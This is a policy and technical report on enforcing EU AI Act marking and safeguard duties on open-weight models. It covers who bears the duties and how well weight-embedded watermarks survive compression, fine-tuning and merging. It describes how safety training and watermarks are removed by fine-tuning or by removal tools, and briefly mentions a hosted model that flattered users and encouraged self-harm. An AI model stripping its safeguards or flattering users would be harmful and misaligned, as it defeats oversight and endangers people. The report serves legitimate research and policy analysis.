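# Enforcing Required AI Safeguards on Open-Weight Models, and the Law on Tools That Remove Them

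## What do the rules require, and what changes when a model can be downloaded?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run on their own machine. A hosted model stays on a company's servers, and people reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. European Union law now requires AI companies to build certain controls into what they offer, including machine-readable marks on generated content and safeguards against sexual deepfakes. A company can keep those controls on in a model it hosts, but not in copies that other people have downloaded, and independent developers publish tools that remove them. The legal question is who is responsible when a required control is missing.

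A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Training is the long computation that sets them. Inference is running the finished model, which means that separate software loads the weights, takes in a request and computes a reply. For text, the software produces roughly one word at a time, using the weights to compute a probability for each possible next word and then picking one. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, to give it a new skill or style or to change what it refuses to do. It changes the weights and usually costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did.

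There are several levels of access between hosted and open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the evidence, gives examples of each: Midjourney v7, which users can reach only through a particular application; Claude 4, which other companies can connect to their own software; GPT-5, which customers can also fine-tune, though the weights stay with OpenAI; and Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, whose weights anyone can download. Developers of downloadable models usually keep the training code and data private, so most of these models aren't open source, though people often call them that. This hardly matters for control, because anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it, whatever the licence says.

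### Three kinds of control, and where each one operates

The EU's AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains an example of each main kind of required control.

The most familiar required safeguard is a mark on generated content. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that offer systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial (European Commission, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*). The mark may be a watermark, which is part of the content itself (such as a statistical pattern in the choice of words), or provenance metadata, which is signed information attached to the file. A voluntary EU code calls for signatories to use at least two layers of marking where necessary, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*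 (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic, which hosts its Claude models, explained in August 2026 how it would mark Claude's text.

The requirement for safeguards against prohibited content is newer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 to ban systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to a company that releases a system if the system's purpose is to produce such material, or if the system will foreseeably and repeatably produce it without significant technical modification and the company has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. The preamble suggests possible safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, restricting usage, detecting abuse,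 and having procedures for acting on complaints.

The remaining kind is risk controls on the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations carries "systemic risk", meaning it could do serious damage to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights across the Union. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company behind such a model must test it, including by attacking it, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Releasing the model under an open-source licence does not exempt the company from these duties. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), gives examples of suitable measures, such as filtering training data and initially limiting access to vetted users.

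Within each of these legal categories, a control can be in the weights, in the software that runs them, or on the company's server. Its location matters more here than its legal category.

| Control | In the weights | In the software that runs the model | On the company's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on generated content | A tendency, learned in training, to produce marked output | A step that adjusts the choice of words or pixels, or writes metadata into the file | A service that checks whether content carries the company's mark |
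| Safeguards against prohibited content | Cleaned training data; training to refuse | Filters on requests and outputs | Abuse detection across accounts; bans; handling of complaints |
| Risk controls on the most capable models | Filtered training data; training to refuse | Filters on requests and outputs | Access for vetted users only; monitoring; protection against theft |

The difference between the last two columns matters little in practice for a hosted model, because the company runs the software on its own machines. It matters for a downloaded model, because the server has no part in what happens on the user's machine and everything in the software column depends on the person running the copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think filters are well worth publishing alongside a model's weights, but say that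 anyone who has the model can trivially disable them. Marking has the same weakness. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that companies offering hosted access can add watermarks and metadata as the model runs, whereas someone running open weights locally can use software that doesn't add them.

When someone downloads a model, only the controls built into its weights are included. How well those controls survive in the downloaded copy is a separate and difficult technical question.

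### What a company can do after release, and what it loses

A hosted model and an open-weight model may be equally safe on the day of release. The difference between them appears later, when somebody finds a fault in the model or starts to abuse it.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can still do at that point: watch how people use the model, limit how much they use it, spot and investigate abuse, cut people off, improve the safeguards, or shut the model down. None of this works on a copy that someone has downloaded. Few people dispute that loss of control, though they disagree about how much it matters. Toh and Jain want the most capable models kept off public download, but Tse and colleagues describe the loss in much the same terms, and their framework is partly the work of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models itself.

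A company that hosts a model can monitor requests and replies, and can connect a pattern of abuse to an account. A developer who has published the weights can't see how people use the downloaded copies, and usually can't trace a harmful output back to whoever produced it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* mentions indirect methods, such as watching software repositories and public forums, collecting reports from users, and offering rewards to people who find flaws. These can show that a kind of misuse exists, but they are a poor way of finding out who is doing it or how often.

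**Updating.** In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. If OpenAI published a corrected version of gpt-oss-120b, every existing copy would stay unchanged until its holder replaced it, and a holder who prefers the faulty version would have no reason to do so.

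**Suspension.** A host can close an account, slow it down, or switch off one feature while it investigates a complaint. Someone running a downloaded copy has no account with the developer to close or restrict. Hosted models can still be tampered with, and researchers have stripped safety training from one through the service that lets customers fine-tune it. Toh and Jain note that the host can detect such an attack and revoke access, but that nobody can do either with open weights.

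**Withdrawal.** The AI Act, as consolidated in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), distinguishes between withdrawing and recalling an AI system. *Withdrawal* stops a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. *Recall* means getting it back from those who already have it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. The definitions concern AI systems, but they fit model weights fairly well. A developer can take down its own download page, which Casper and colleagues accept can make a model much harder to get, but it cannot recall the copies people already have. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* undertake to withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its risks turn out to be unacceptable. They cannot carry out the recall if the model's weights are public.

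The same code requires signatories to protect a model's weights against theft only until they publish or securely delete them. Protecting the weights from theft serves no purpose once anyone can download them.

A company can therefore open a closed model at any time, but it can't close the model again afterward. For this reason, some developers open their models gradually. Tse and colleagues describe the release of GLM-5.3, which went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through hosted access, and only after safety evaluations to public download. The developer could still have stopped at any stage before public download.

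Control over each copy of an open-weight model passes to whoever runs it. A firm that serves a downloaded model to customers from its own machines can monitor, update, suspend and withdraw that service, as the original developer could have done. A person running the model alone at home has the same powers but may not want to use them.

The loss of central control also brings most of the benefits of open-weight models. An organisation with sensitive data can run a model without sending that data to anyone else. Researchers can examine its internals, which hosted access alone doesn't allow, and small developers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect.

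### Who is in the chain

Suppose a company trains an image model and publishes the weights. It is the *original developer*, and under the AI Act it is normally a provider, meaning anyone who develops a model or system and puts it on the market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it.

A hobbyist who downloads the model, fine-tunes it to draw in a certain style and uploads the result is a *downstream modifier*. A *hosting site* such as Hugging Face offers both the original and the modified model for download but trained neither. An advertising agency that then uses the modified version in a campaign is a *deployer*. The parties so far are all fairly easy to find.

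Next comes a *private user*, who makes pictures with the same file for personal amusement. The Act's duties on deployers don't cover purely personal, non-professional use. The European Commission gives a striking example: a person who generates deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media is outside the Act's scope, though someone who regularly earns money that way is not. (Other laws, criminal law included, may still apply.)

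Last, an *independent toolmaker*, a programmer with no connection to any of these people, publishes a program that removes marks from images or safeguards from models. The toolmaker may never have trained or hosted a model, or generated forbidden content. The Act's definition of an "operator" covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. It does not cover someone who only publishes a tool, unless the tool is itself an AI system.

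Real chains are longer and more complicated than this. According to Toh and Jain, public repositories hold millions of models, a substantial share of which derive from relatively few original releases. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They add that a model may pass through many hands in several countries, which makes it hard to say who is accountable for a harm.

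Skill also varies along the chain. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who change no weights and rely on ready-made bypass tools and published tricks, from skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of the original developer. Modifying the very largest models still takes serious computing power and expertise, but once one capable team has stripped a model's safeguards and republished it, people with no technical ability can download the result. Much of the practical capacity to defeat controls thus comes from a fairly small group who modify models or write tools, which is a large part of the case for aiming a law at toolmakers.

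"Tool" covers two different things, however. Some tools remove the mark from a finished image, recording or text. They work equally well on the output of hosted and downloaded models, so keeping the weights secret doesn't protect against them. The user has to apply them to each new item, and they leave the model's other safeguards intact.

Other tools alter a model's weights or the software that runs them. They need a copy of the model, which in practice usually means an open-weight one. A single use can affect everything the copy produces from then on, and the user can pass the altered copy to others. These tools are also harder to distinguish from ordinary ones. The software that fine-tunes a model to refuse less is often the same software that fine-tunes it to write better Welsh, whereas a program that only erases marks has fewer innocent uses, such as testing how robust the marks are.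 A ban written for content tools may not cover model tools at all, and one broad enough to cover both may also cover much everyday engineering.

Once a model's weights are public, the original developer no longer controls the copies, and the person running one may be a private user outside the scope of a rule on required controls. This raises two questions for the rest of the report. Whom can such a rule bind? And if it can't bind anyone able to keep the controls in place, can the law instead bind the makers of tools that remove them?

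## Whom does the EU AI Act bind once weights are public?

The EU's marking duty binds the provider of an AI system, and a set of weights is not a system. A laboratory that only publishes weights therefore has no duty to make the model mark what it generates. A firm that builds an app on the same weights and sells it under its own name has that duty, even if it did not change the model. A person who runs the weights at home for fun almost certainly has no duty.

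These answers rest largely on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July 2026, about two weeks before the duty took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. But the guidelines are the best available guide to who risks a fine, because the authorities that enforce the duty will presumably follow them for now. On one point that matters here, the Commission changed its position between the draft and the final version.

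### What a provider has to do

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires the provider to mark the output and to give people who come across it a way to check for the mark. The European Commission considers a mark without a detector to be a breach. This will likely burden small developers, since keeping a detector available is more work than writing a line of metadata into a file.

The marking and detection must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible. "Robust" means that detection should still work after ordinary alterations and deliberate attacks. A provider needn't use techniques that are experimental or that nobody offers yet. But feasibility is an objective standard. The Commission allows the cost of a technique to count, but doesn't lower the standard for a provider with little money or skill. A lone developer who qualifies as a provider therefore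 faces much the same standard as a large company.

The marking duty does not cover source code, single words or image captions, so somebody who fine-tunes a model only to write code does not have to mark its output, however they package the model. Standard editing is also exempt. The European Commission counts correcting grammar, translating a text and removing red-eye from a photograph as exempt, but not summarising a text or removing a person from a photograph in a way that changes its meaning.

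Labelling, under Article 50(4), is a separate duty from marking, though people often confuse the two. The provider must mark output in a machine-readable way, while the deployer must add a visible notice that a deepfake, or certain text on matters of public interest, came from AI. An advertising agency that publishes a deepfake of a celebrity has to label it whether or not the software marked it.

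### When a model becomes a system

The European Commission accepts that Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose AI models. It encourages model developers to build in marking anyway, partly to make compliance easier for the firms that use their models, but developers do not have to do so. However, developers of models with systemic risk have a separate duty to reduce that risk, and the Commission thinks marking may, where appropriate, be part of how they do it. A regulator could conceivably use that duty to press the developer of a very large open-weight model to build in marking.

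Article 2(12), reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 2*, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they fall under Article 50. An open-source image generator must therefore mark its output like any other. The duty does not cover open-source components, such as models, datasets or software that other people will build into a system. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a component must also not itself be an AI system "in part or in whole". The phrase is odd, because a model is usually meant to become part of a system. But it can hardly mean that the duty covers weights released on their own, given what the Commission accepts about models elsewhere in the guidelines.

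Much therefore depends on when a model becomes a system. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, cites recital 97 of the Act, under which a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A file of weights clearly isn't a system, while a program that a user installs, opens and types a request into clearly is. A web page where visitors can try the model also looks like a system, since they can use it as it stands. A repository containing the weights and a short script for running them, which is a common way to publish models, is harder to classify.

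Because of the distinction between components and systems, a working image generator can exist on a user's computer without anyone having placed it on the market. One developer can publish bare weights, and an unconnected programmer can publish a free interface with no model in it. Each has released only a component, and the user combines the two.

If the user is a business, the Act probably still applies. In one European Commission example, an organisation that develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service for its own use under its own name counts as a provider. An agency that assembled an image generator for its own staff would seem to be one too. A narrow exception covers strictly technical output, such as engineering designs, that stays inside the company, but advertisements wouldn't qualify.

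The Act also excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. A university team can therefore use a generator that doesn't mark its output in an experiment on whether people can recognise synthetic faces. If the team also offers the generator to the public for other purposes, the generator is no longer solely for research, and the ordinary duties apply to it.

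### Changing somebody else's model

A downstream modifier can become a provider in two different ways, and the tests for them have little in common.

Who counts as the provider of a *system* depends mostly on whose name is on it. The European Commission gives the example of a company that modifies another provider's generative system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. The company becomes the provider of a new system, with its own marking duty, and the earlier provider stays responsible only for the earlier system. The Commission sets no minimum amount of training for a modified system to count as new. Unlike California law, Article 50 doesn't require the earlier provider to pass the marking duty on by contract.

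The European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which are also non-binding, treat someone who modifies a *general-purpose model* as the provider of the modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission says that most fine-tuning will stay below this threshold, and that it set the threshold high so that developers could build on existing models without much regulatory burden.

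Suppose the original training took 3×10^24 arithmetic operations. The threshold for a modifier is a third of that, or 10^24. A hobbyist's fine-tune might take 10^20, so it would take ten thousand of them to reach the threshold. According to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a third of the Act's general thresholds, which is about 3.3×10^22 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3×10^24 for one with systemic risk. In this example, not knowing the original figure makes the modifier's threshold thirty times lower, but the hobbyist's fine-tune still takes less than a three-hundredth of that.

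The hobbyist is therefore not the provider of a general-purpose model, but may still be the provider of a system. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, reaches the same conclusion about a company that fine-tunes a model modestly and sells a product built on it. The company is only a system provider, and the original developer keeps the duties for the model.

The European Commission uses computation as a rule of thumb for whether a modification has significantly changed a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The measure is crude, because fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards can take very little computation and still make the model considerably more dangerous. The Commission also says that each case needs its own assessment, so an authority might argue that a small but harmful modification counts as significant, though this would go against the rule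 of thumb.

The one-third test hardly matters for marking. A modifier who exceeded the threshold would have to document the modification, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. None of these duties involves marking, because Article 50 doesn't bind model providers. Only a modifier of a systemic-risk model would also have to reduce risk.

### One image model in five hands

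Suppose a laboratory outside the EU trains an image model with those 3×10^24 operations and publishes the weights. A hobbyist fine-tunes them and uploads the result to a hosting site. A firm in the EU downloads the hobbyist's version, builds an app on it and sells subscriptions. A private user downloads the same version and runs it at home.

| Who | Marking duty under Article 50(2) | Who could enforce it |
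|---|---|---|
| Laboratory outside the EU | None for publishing weights alone | Nobody; the EU's AI Office enforces its separate duties as a model provider |
| Hobbyist | None for bare weights; possibly, for a ready-to-use generator | A national market surveillance authority |
| Hosting site | None for storing and offering the files | Nobody |
| Firm selling the app | Full duty to mark and to make detection possible | A national market surveillance authority |
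| Private user | None, on the Commission's reading | Nobody |

If the laboratory also ran its own image service for people in the EU, the Act would bind it as a system provider wherever it was based. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU if people use their system's output in the Union, but the European Commission reads this rule somewhat narrowly. If an American designer makes a picture with an app that its maker never offered in Europe, and the picture happens to appear on a French website, that alone shouldn't bring the app's maker under the marking duty. Authorities may still treat the picture itself as non-compliant.

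The laboratory published only weights, so it has only the duties of a model provider. If the licence is genuinely free and open-source, those duties are to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

**The hobbyist** is the hardest of the five to classify. Uploading fine-tuned weights is publishing a component, so there is no marking duty. If the hobbyist adds an interface and uploads a program that anyone can install and use, that program is a system, and the question is whether the hobbyist has placed it on the market. The Act's definition requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free, so giving the program away doesn't settle the question.

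*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* calls the exact boundary of "commercial" a somewhat open question and draws on two related sources to interpret the term. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product law, the test depends on how regular the supply is and what the supplier intends, and occasional supplies by hobbyists are in principle excluded. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, treats free and open-source software as non-commercial if its maker doesn't earn money from it, though that law probably doesn't control how a court would read the AI Act. A hobbyist who occasionally uploads a free program is probably outside the duty, but someone who sells subscriptions, or releases a new version every month to attract paying clients, is probably covered.

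A person can also become a provider by putting a system *into service*. The definition in SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope*, an annotated copy of the provision, covers supplying a system for first use directly to the deployer, or for one's own use, and does not mention commercial activity. It is unclear whether a public upload counts as supplying deployers "directly".

**The hosting site** has no duties under Article 50, which binds only providers and deployers, because the site neither developed the model nor uses it. In its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission treats the developer who uploads a model, not the repository, as the provider. In its July 2026 guidelines, the Commission concludes that hosts that spread other people's AI-generated *content* are not deployers, though it strongly encourages them to leave marks in place. That reasoning extends easily to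 a site that only stores models, but it would not cover one that also ran them for visitors as its own service.

**The firm** has the full duty, and nobody upstream shares it. It can add marks in its own software or rely on marks the laboratory built into the model, but either way it must be able to show that the result complies. It remains responsible even if the hobbyist's fine-tuning damaged the laboratory's watermark. A firm that hasn't signed the EU's voluntary code on marking should also expect more questions, because the European Commission wants non-signatories to compare their measures with the code's and explain how theirs achieve compliance.

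Which authority enforces the marking duty depends largely on who made the model. Under the amendments the EU adopted in July 2026, the Commission's AI Office alone oversees a system whose provider, or a company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also oversees systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities oversee most other systems. A firm that builds an app on another developer's open weights therefore normally answers to a national authority, while that developer would answer to the AI Office for its own app. The one-third test could affect marking only by changing the enforcer. If the firm retrained the model so heavily that it became the model's provider, its app would seem to pass to the AI Office. Open weights therefore spread enforcement of the marking duty across the member states, and some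 national authorities will be better equipped for this than others.

The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the *lower* of the two figures. A small firm with a turnover of €4 million can therefore be fined at most €120,000, while a large company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million. As worded, the Act sets a limit of €15 million for a hobbyist who isn't running a business, but every fine must be proportionate, so one of that size is unlikely.

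**The private user** has no marking duty, because the provider has that duty, and no labelling duty, because Article 2(10) exempts purely personal use. In the European Commission's example of a family Christmas card with deepfakes, the software provider must mark the deepfakes, but the sender needn't label them.

The Commission reversed its position on deepfakes posted on social media, which the exemption also covers. In its consultation draft, it took the view that a deepfake made available to the public should not count as purely personal. In the final version, it took more or less the opposite view. The text of the Act had not changed on this point, so a court could still prefer the earlier reading.

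A private user who assembles a generator from downloaded parts probably isn't its provider, because the better reading of the Act is that a provider must act under their own name or trademark. A person alone at a computer isn't offering anything to anyone under any name, and the Commission's own example of own use involves a company or a public body. Read very literally, the Act could still make that person a provider who must mark their own pictures, since putting a system into service includes doing so for one's own use and Article 2(10) lifts only the duties of *deployers*. An authority is unlikely to pursue a private individual on this theory.

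Article 50 also does not forbid private users from removing the marks on AI-generated content. The voluntary code on marking has a clause on removal tools, but that code binds only those who sign it.

### Old systems and old pictures

The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The new ban on systems that generate sexual deepfakes began to apply on the same day. Systems that first reached the market after 2 August had no grace period. This includes a modified version that someone released under their own name in September, even if the original dates from 2023, because the Commission regards the modified version as a new system.

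Pictures that a system generated before 2 August need no retroactive mark. The provider of an open-source image generator from 2023 can publish a new version that marks its output, and had to take the necessary steps by 2 December, but a new version does not change the copies that people have already downloaded. The Act probably could not hold the provider responsible for those copies, at least if the provider did what it could, because feasibility is part of the standard.

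### Gaps in the law, and people who are hard to reach

Unmarked pictures from open-weight models come about for two quite different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes nobody has broken the law, because the laboratory had no duty to build marks into its weights, the hosting site had no duty to ask for them, and the private user had no duty to add them. In such cases an authority could not act under Article 50, even with unlimited staff and perfect information. The law would have to change, for example by extending the marking duty to model developers.

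In other cases somebody has a duty, but the authority can't find them or make them comply. The firm in the example is easy to deal with because it is in the EU, has customers and takes payments. If it had no staff or assets in Europe, an order or a fine would be much harder to enforce. The European Union gave the AI Office power to inspect business premises, but only in the Union. It can also impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover, but these would have little effect on somebody with no income and nothing in Europe to seize. Even the laboratory may have no European address, because according to the European Commission, providers of models under a free and open-source licence don't have to appoint a representative in the EU unless the models carry systemic risk.

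Hobbyists could be even harder to reach. Many people publish software under a pseudonym, so an authority may know only a user name. It would have to identify the person, establish that they uploaded a system and not just a component, and show that the activity was commercial or that they had put the system into service. Anyone may lodge a complaint about a missing mark, which helps an authority find out that an app exists but does little to prove who is behind it.

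In practice, the authority will often start from an unmarked image found online, which may not show how it was made. It may have come from an app whose provider ignored the marking duty, a generator that a private person assembled at home, or a compliant app whose mark somebody later removed. Only the first case involves a breach of Article 50(2). More inspectors and better cooperation with other countries would help against negligent app providers, but images made at home are likely to carry a mark only if the weights themselves produce it.

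## Can a required control be built into the weights?

A required control can be only partly built into the weights. A developer can train a text model so that its output carries a watermark no matter what software runs the model. The best of these watermarks survive compression, but a modest amount of further training usually destroys most of the signal. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data has a longer-lasting effect, but only against some kinds of harm. Training a model to refuse requests is common, but it is the easiest of these safeguards to undo.

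### Why most marks depend on whoever runs the model

Hosted services usually watermark text as the software picks each word. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation*, a news report from August 2026, describes Anthropic doing this for Claude and Google doing it for Gemini. For images, OpenAI combines an invisible pattern in the pixels with signed metadata.

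Someone who runs downloaded weights with software that lacks this step gets unmarked text without removing anything. Signed metadata is also weaker on a home computer, because a signature shows where a file came from only while the signing key stays secret, and a program that signs files on the user's machine normally has to contain the key. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), whose working groups Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann chaired, exempts signatories from keeping the key confidential where local use makes that impossible.

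This example of a text watermark simplifies a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, and does not describe any company's scheme. Before each word, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to select half of the vocabulary, in a random-looking way, as "green". It then adds a small bonus to the score of every green word before it picks the next word. If a green word and a non-green word would otherwise be equally likely, a bonus of 2 on the model's logarithmic scale raises the green word's chance of being picked over the other from 50% to about 88%.

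The bonus has little effect when only one word fits. After "the United States of", the next word will almost certainly be "America", whether or not it is green. Boilerplate computer code therefore carries a weaker mark than a short story.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It works out which words were green when the software chose them, and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words in the passage, G is the number of green ones, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary that is green at each step. Chance alone would give about γT green words. The square root is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation around that figure, so z measures how many standard deviations the passage lies above chance. (Real systems count tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

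Suppose γ is 0.5 and a 200-word passage contains 130 green words. Unmarked text would average 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. Roughly one in 90,000 unmarked passages would score that high, so the result is strong evidence of a watermark.

If somebody pastes the passage into an essay with 200 words of their own, 100 of them green, T rises to 400, G rises to 230, and z falls to 3.0. Unmarked text scores that high in about one passage in 740. With another 500 unmarked words, z falls to 2.0, which unmarked text reaches in about one passage in 44. The surplus stays at 30 green words, but chance variation grows with the length of the text. Mixing marked text with ordinary writing therefore weakens the evidence even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

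These odds matter because a detector needs a threshold. A university that checked a million human-written essays and flagged every score above 3.0 would wrongly accuse about 1,350 people. Raising the threshold would reduce false accusations, but the detector would miss more marked text.

### Watermarks that the weights produce themselves

To mark the output of a downloaded model, a developer has to change the weights themselves so that the model is more likely to produce certain words. One way is distillation, in which the developer runs a model with an ordinary watermark and trains a second model to imitate its output, including the bias toward those words. Gu and colleagues showed in 2024 that this works. Other methods edit the weights directly, with little or no training.

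The property that matters most here is whether the detector still works after someone changes the model. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) named this *durability* in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*. They tested four existing methods and a variant of their own on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and judged none of them durable.

Several groups have since tried to do better. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains the model and the detector's rule together, so that the detector looks for the pattern the model actually learned. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) prepares a model of 8 billion weights for merging with other models. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) writes the watermark into the final layer of two 7-billion-weight models, the layer that turns the model's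 internal state into a score for each possible next word. The modified layer favours one of a fixed set of green lists, or a blend of several, depending on the meaning of the text so far. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) reports an independent retest of OpenStamp.

The table gives the share of marked texts that the detectors caught.

| Test | Model | Unmodified | After 8-bit compression | After further training |
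|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, distilled green-list mark | Llama-2-7B | 99% | 99% | 35% after 500 steps on web text; 22% after 2,500 |
| Xue and colleagues, their own method | Llama-3-8B | 92% | 77–86% | 43% after 300 steps on mathematics; 17% after 1,500 |
| Scharff and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | About 98% | – | About 15–25% on the subject of the training; 28–40% on others |
| Bakshi and colleagues, OpenStamp | Llama-2-7B | 99.8% | 100% | After training to follow instructions: 100% on news text; 70% on answers to instructions |
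| Shekhar and colleagues, OpenStamp | Llama-2-7B | 94.8% | 94.8% | 28.8% after 500 steps on web text |
| Shekhar and colleagues, OpenStamp | Mistral-7B | 85.4% | 86.0% | 11.6% after 500 steps on web text |

The rows are not a ranking of the methods, because the test conditions differed. Gloaguen and colleagues let the detector wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts, compared with about 1% in the other tests. Shekhar and colleagues scored passages of 64 tokens, while most of the others used about 200. The amount of training in a "step" also varies between tests.

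**Compression** does little harm to the watermark. People commonly store downloaded weights at lower precision to fit large models on smaller machines. Compression methods aim to leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so they tend to preserve the watermark. Pruning, which deletes the less important weights, gives similar results. OpenStamp still detected 90.8% and 85.6% of texts after Shekhar and colleagues removed 30% of the weights in each layer.

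**Further training** is the main problem, and it takes surprisingly little. The 500 steps in Shekhar and colleagues' test used about two million tokens of web text, which is tiny by the field's standards. Bakshi and colleagues also found that OpenStamp faded during such training, though more slowly than the three methods they compared it with.

This seems to happen because ordinary text contains green words only as often as chance would produce, so each step of training on it pulls the model back toward having no preference. When Xue and colleagues trained a marked model further on ordinary text, detection collapsed, but it held up when they used watermarked text. A hobbyist who trains a marked model on ordinary recipes to make it write better ones will therefore weaken the mark without meaning to.

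Scharff and colleagues found that the loss is usually worst on the subject of the new training. The hobbyist's model might still mark news articles fairly well, but it would mark recipes poorly, and people will use it for recipes. A test on general text can therefore overstate how well a fine-tuned model marks its output in practice.

**Merging** combines the weights of two or more models, often to get their skills in one model. It needs no training and little computation, and Hugging Face hosts over 40,000 merged models. When Xue and colleagues merged their marked model in equal parts with the unmarked original, detection fell from 92% to 28%. The detection rate for the best earlier method was 14%.

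Scharff and colleagues made progress on this problem by temporarily merging the model with its unmarked original at each training step and adjusting the weights so that the merged version would still produce the watermark. With one common merging technique, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points over ordinary distillation, and by as much as 51. Merging two fine-tuned descendants of the same marked model also recovered part of the signal that each had lost. But the method doesn't solve the problem of further training, because a single fine-tuned descendant remains poorly marked.

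### Could a better watermark last?

Longer watermark training seems to help a watermark survive later training. Gloaguen and colleagues gave versions of GPT-2, a small and old model, about 9 billion tokens of watermark training, compared with 40 million in the standard recipe. After 2,500 steps of later training on mathematics, the detector caught 81–91% of general texts from these versions, against 48% for the standard one. After the same number of steps on web text, the advantage was much smaller, at 57–63% against 47%. This much watermark training would be expensive for a large model, and nobody knows whether the effect would carry over.

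*MarkTune* (2025) reports quality and detectability close to those of run-time watermarking, along with strong resistance to changes in both the text and the weights. Results from a method's own developers deserve some caution here, because OpenStamp also looked considerably stronger in its developers' tests than in Shekhar and colleagues' tests. (Part of that difference comes from the shorter passages.)

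Detection rates can also be low when the watermark is weakened but still present. OpenStamp's detector compares how likely a passage is under the marked model and under the unmarked original. Shekhar and colleagues counted a passage as marked if it was at least 100 times as likely under the marked model. Suppose each word is 10% more likely under the marked model. A 64-word passage is then about 450 times as likely, and the detector flags it. If further training cuts the advantage to 5% a word, the same passage is only about 23 times as likely, and the detector misses it. With that 5% advantage, a 200-word passage would still be detected, because it would be about 17,000 times as likely.

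Shekhar and colleagues' data are consistent with this. After further training, a randomly chosen passage from the altered Llama model still outscored a randomly chosen unmarked one 97.5% of the time. A lower threshold or longer passages would catch more of the altered model's output, but a lower threshold would also cause more false alarms. Bakshi and colleagues concede that their detector has no single false-positive rate that holds for all human writing and all other models. This is a drawback compared with the green-word count, which has a known chance distribution.

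Theory has not supplied a guarantee either. Shekhar and colleagues derived a mathematical upper limit on the share of marked texts that the detector would miss. The limit was 100% in all eight combinations of model and modification they tried, including the unmodified models. The mathematics is sound, but a limit of 100% allows for the detector missing every marked text, so a developer cannot yet use it to promise a regulator any level of detection.

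These watermarks reduce output quality modestly. Researchers often measure quality by perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts a text, with lower figures meaning more natural text. Xue and colleagues' watermark raised the perplexity of Llama-3-8B's output from 3.6 to 4.2, compared with 4.9 for the distilled green-list watermark. Accuracy on four standard tests fell by at most 0.43 percentage points. Bakshi and colleagues found no statistically significant loss on three such tests. The clearest exception is an agent, a model that works through a task in several steps. Its accuracy fell by 8.4% in relative terms when Xue and colleagues watermarked its final answers.

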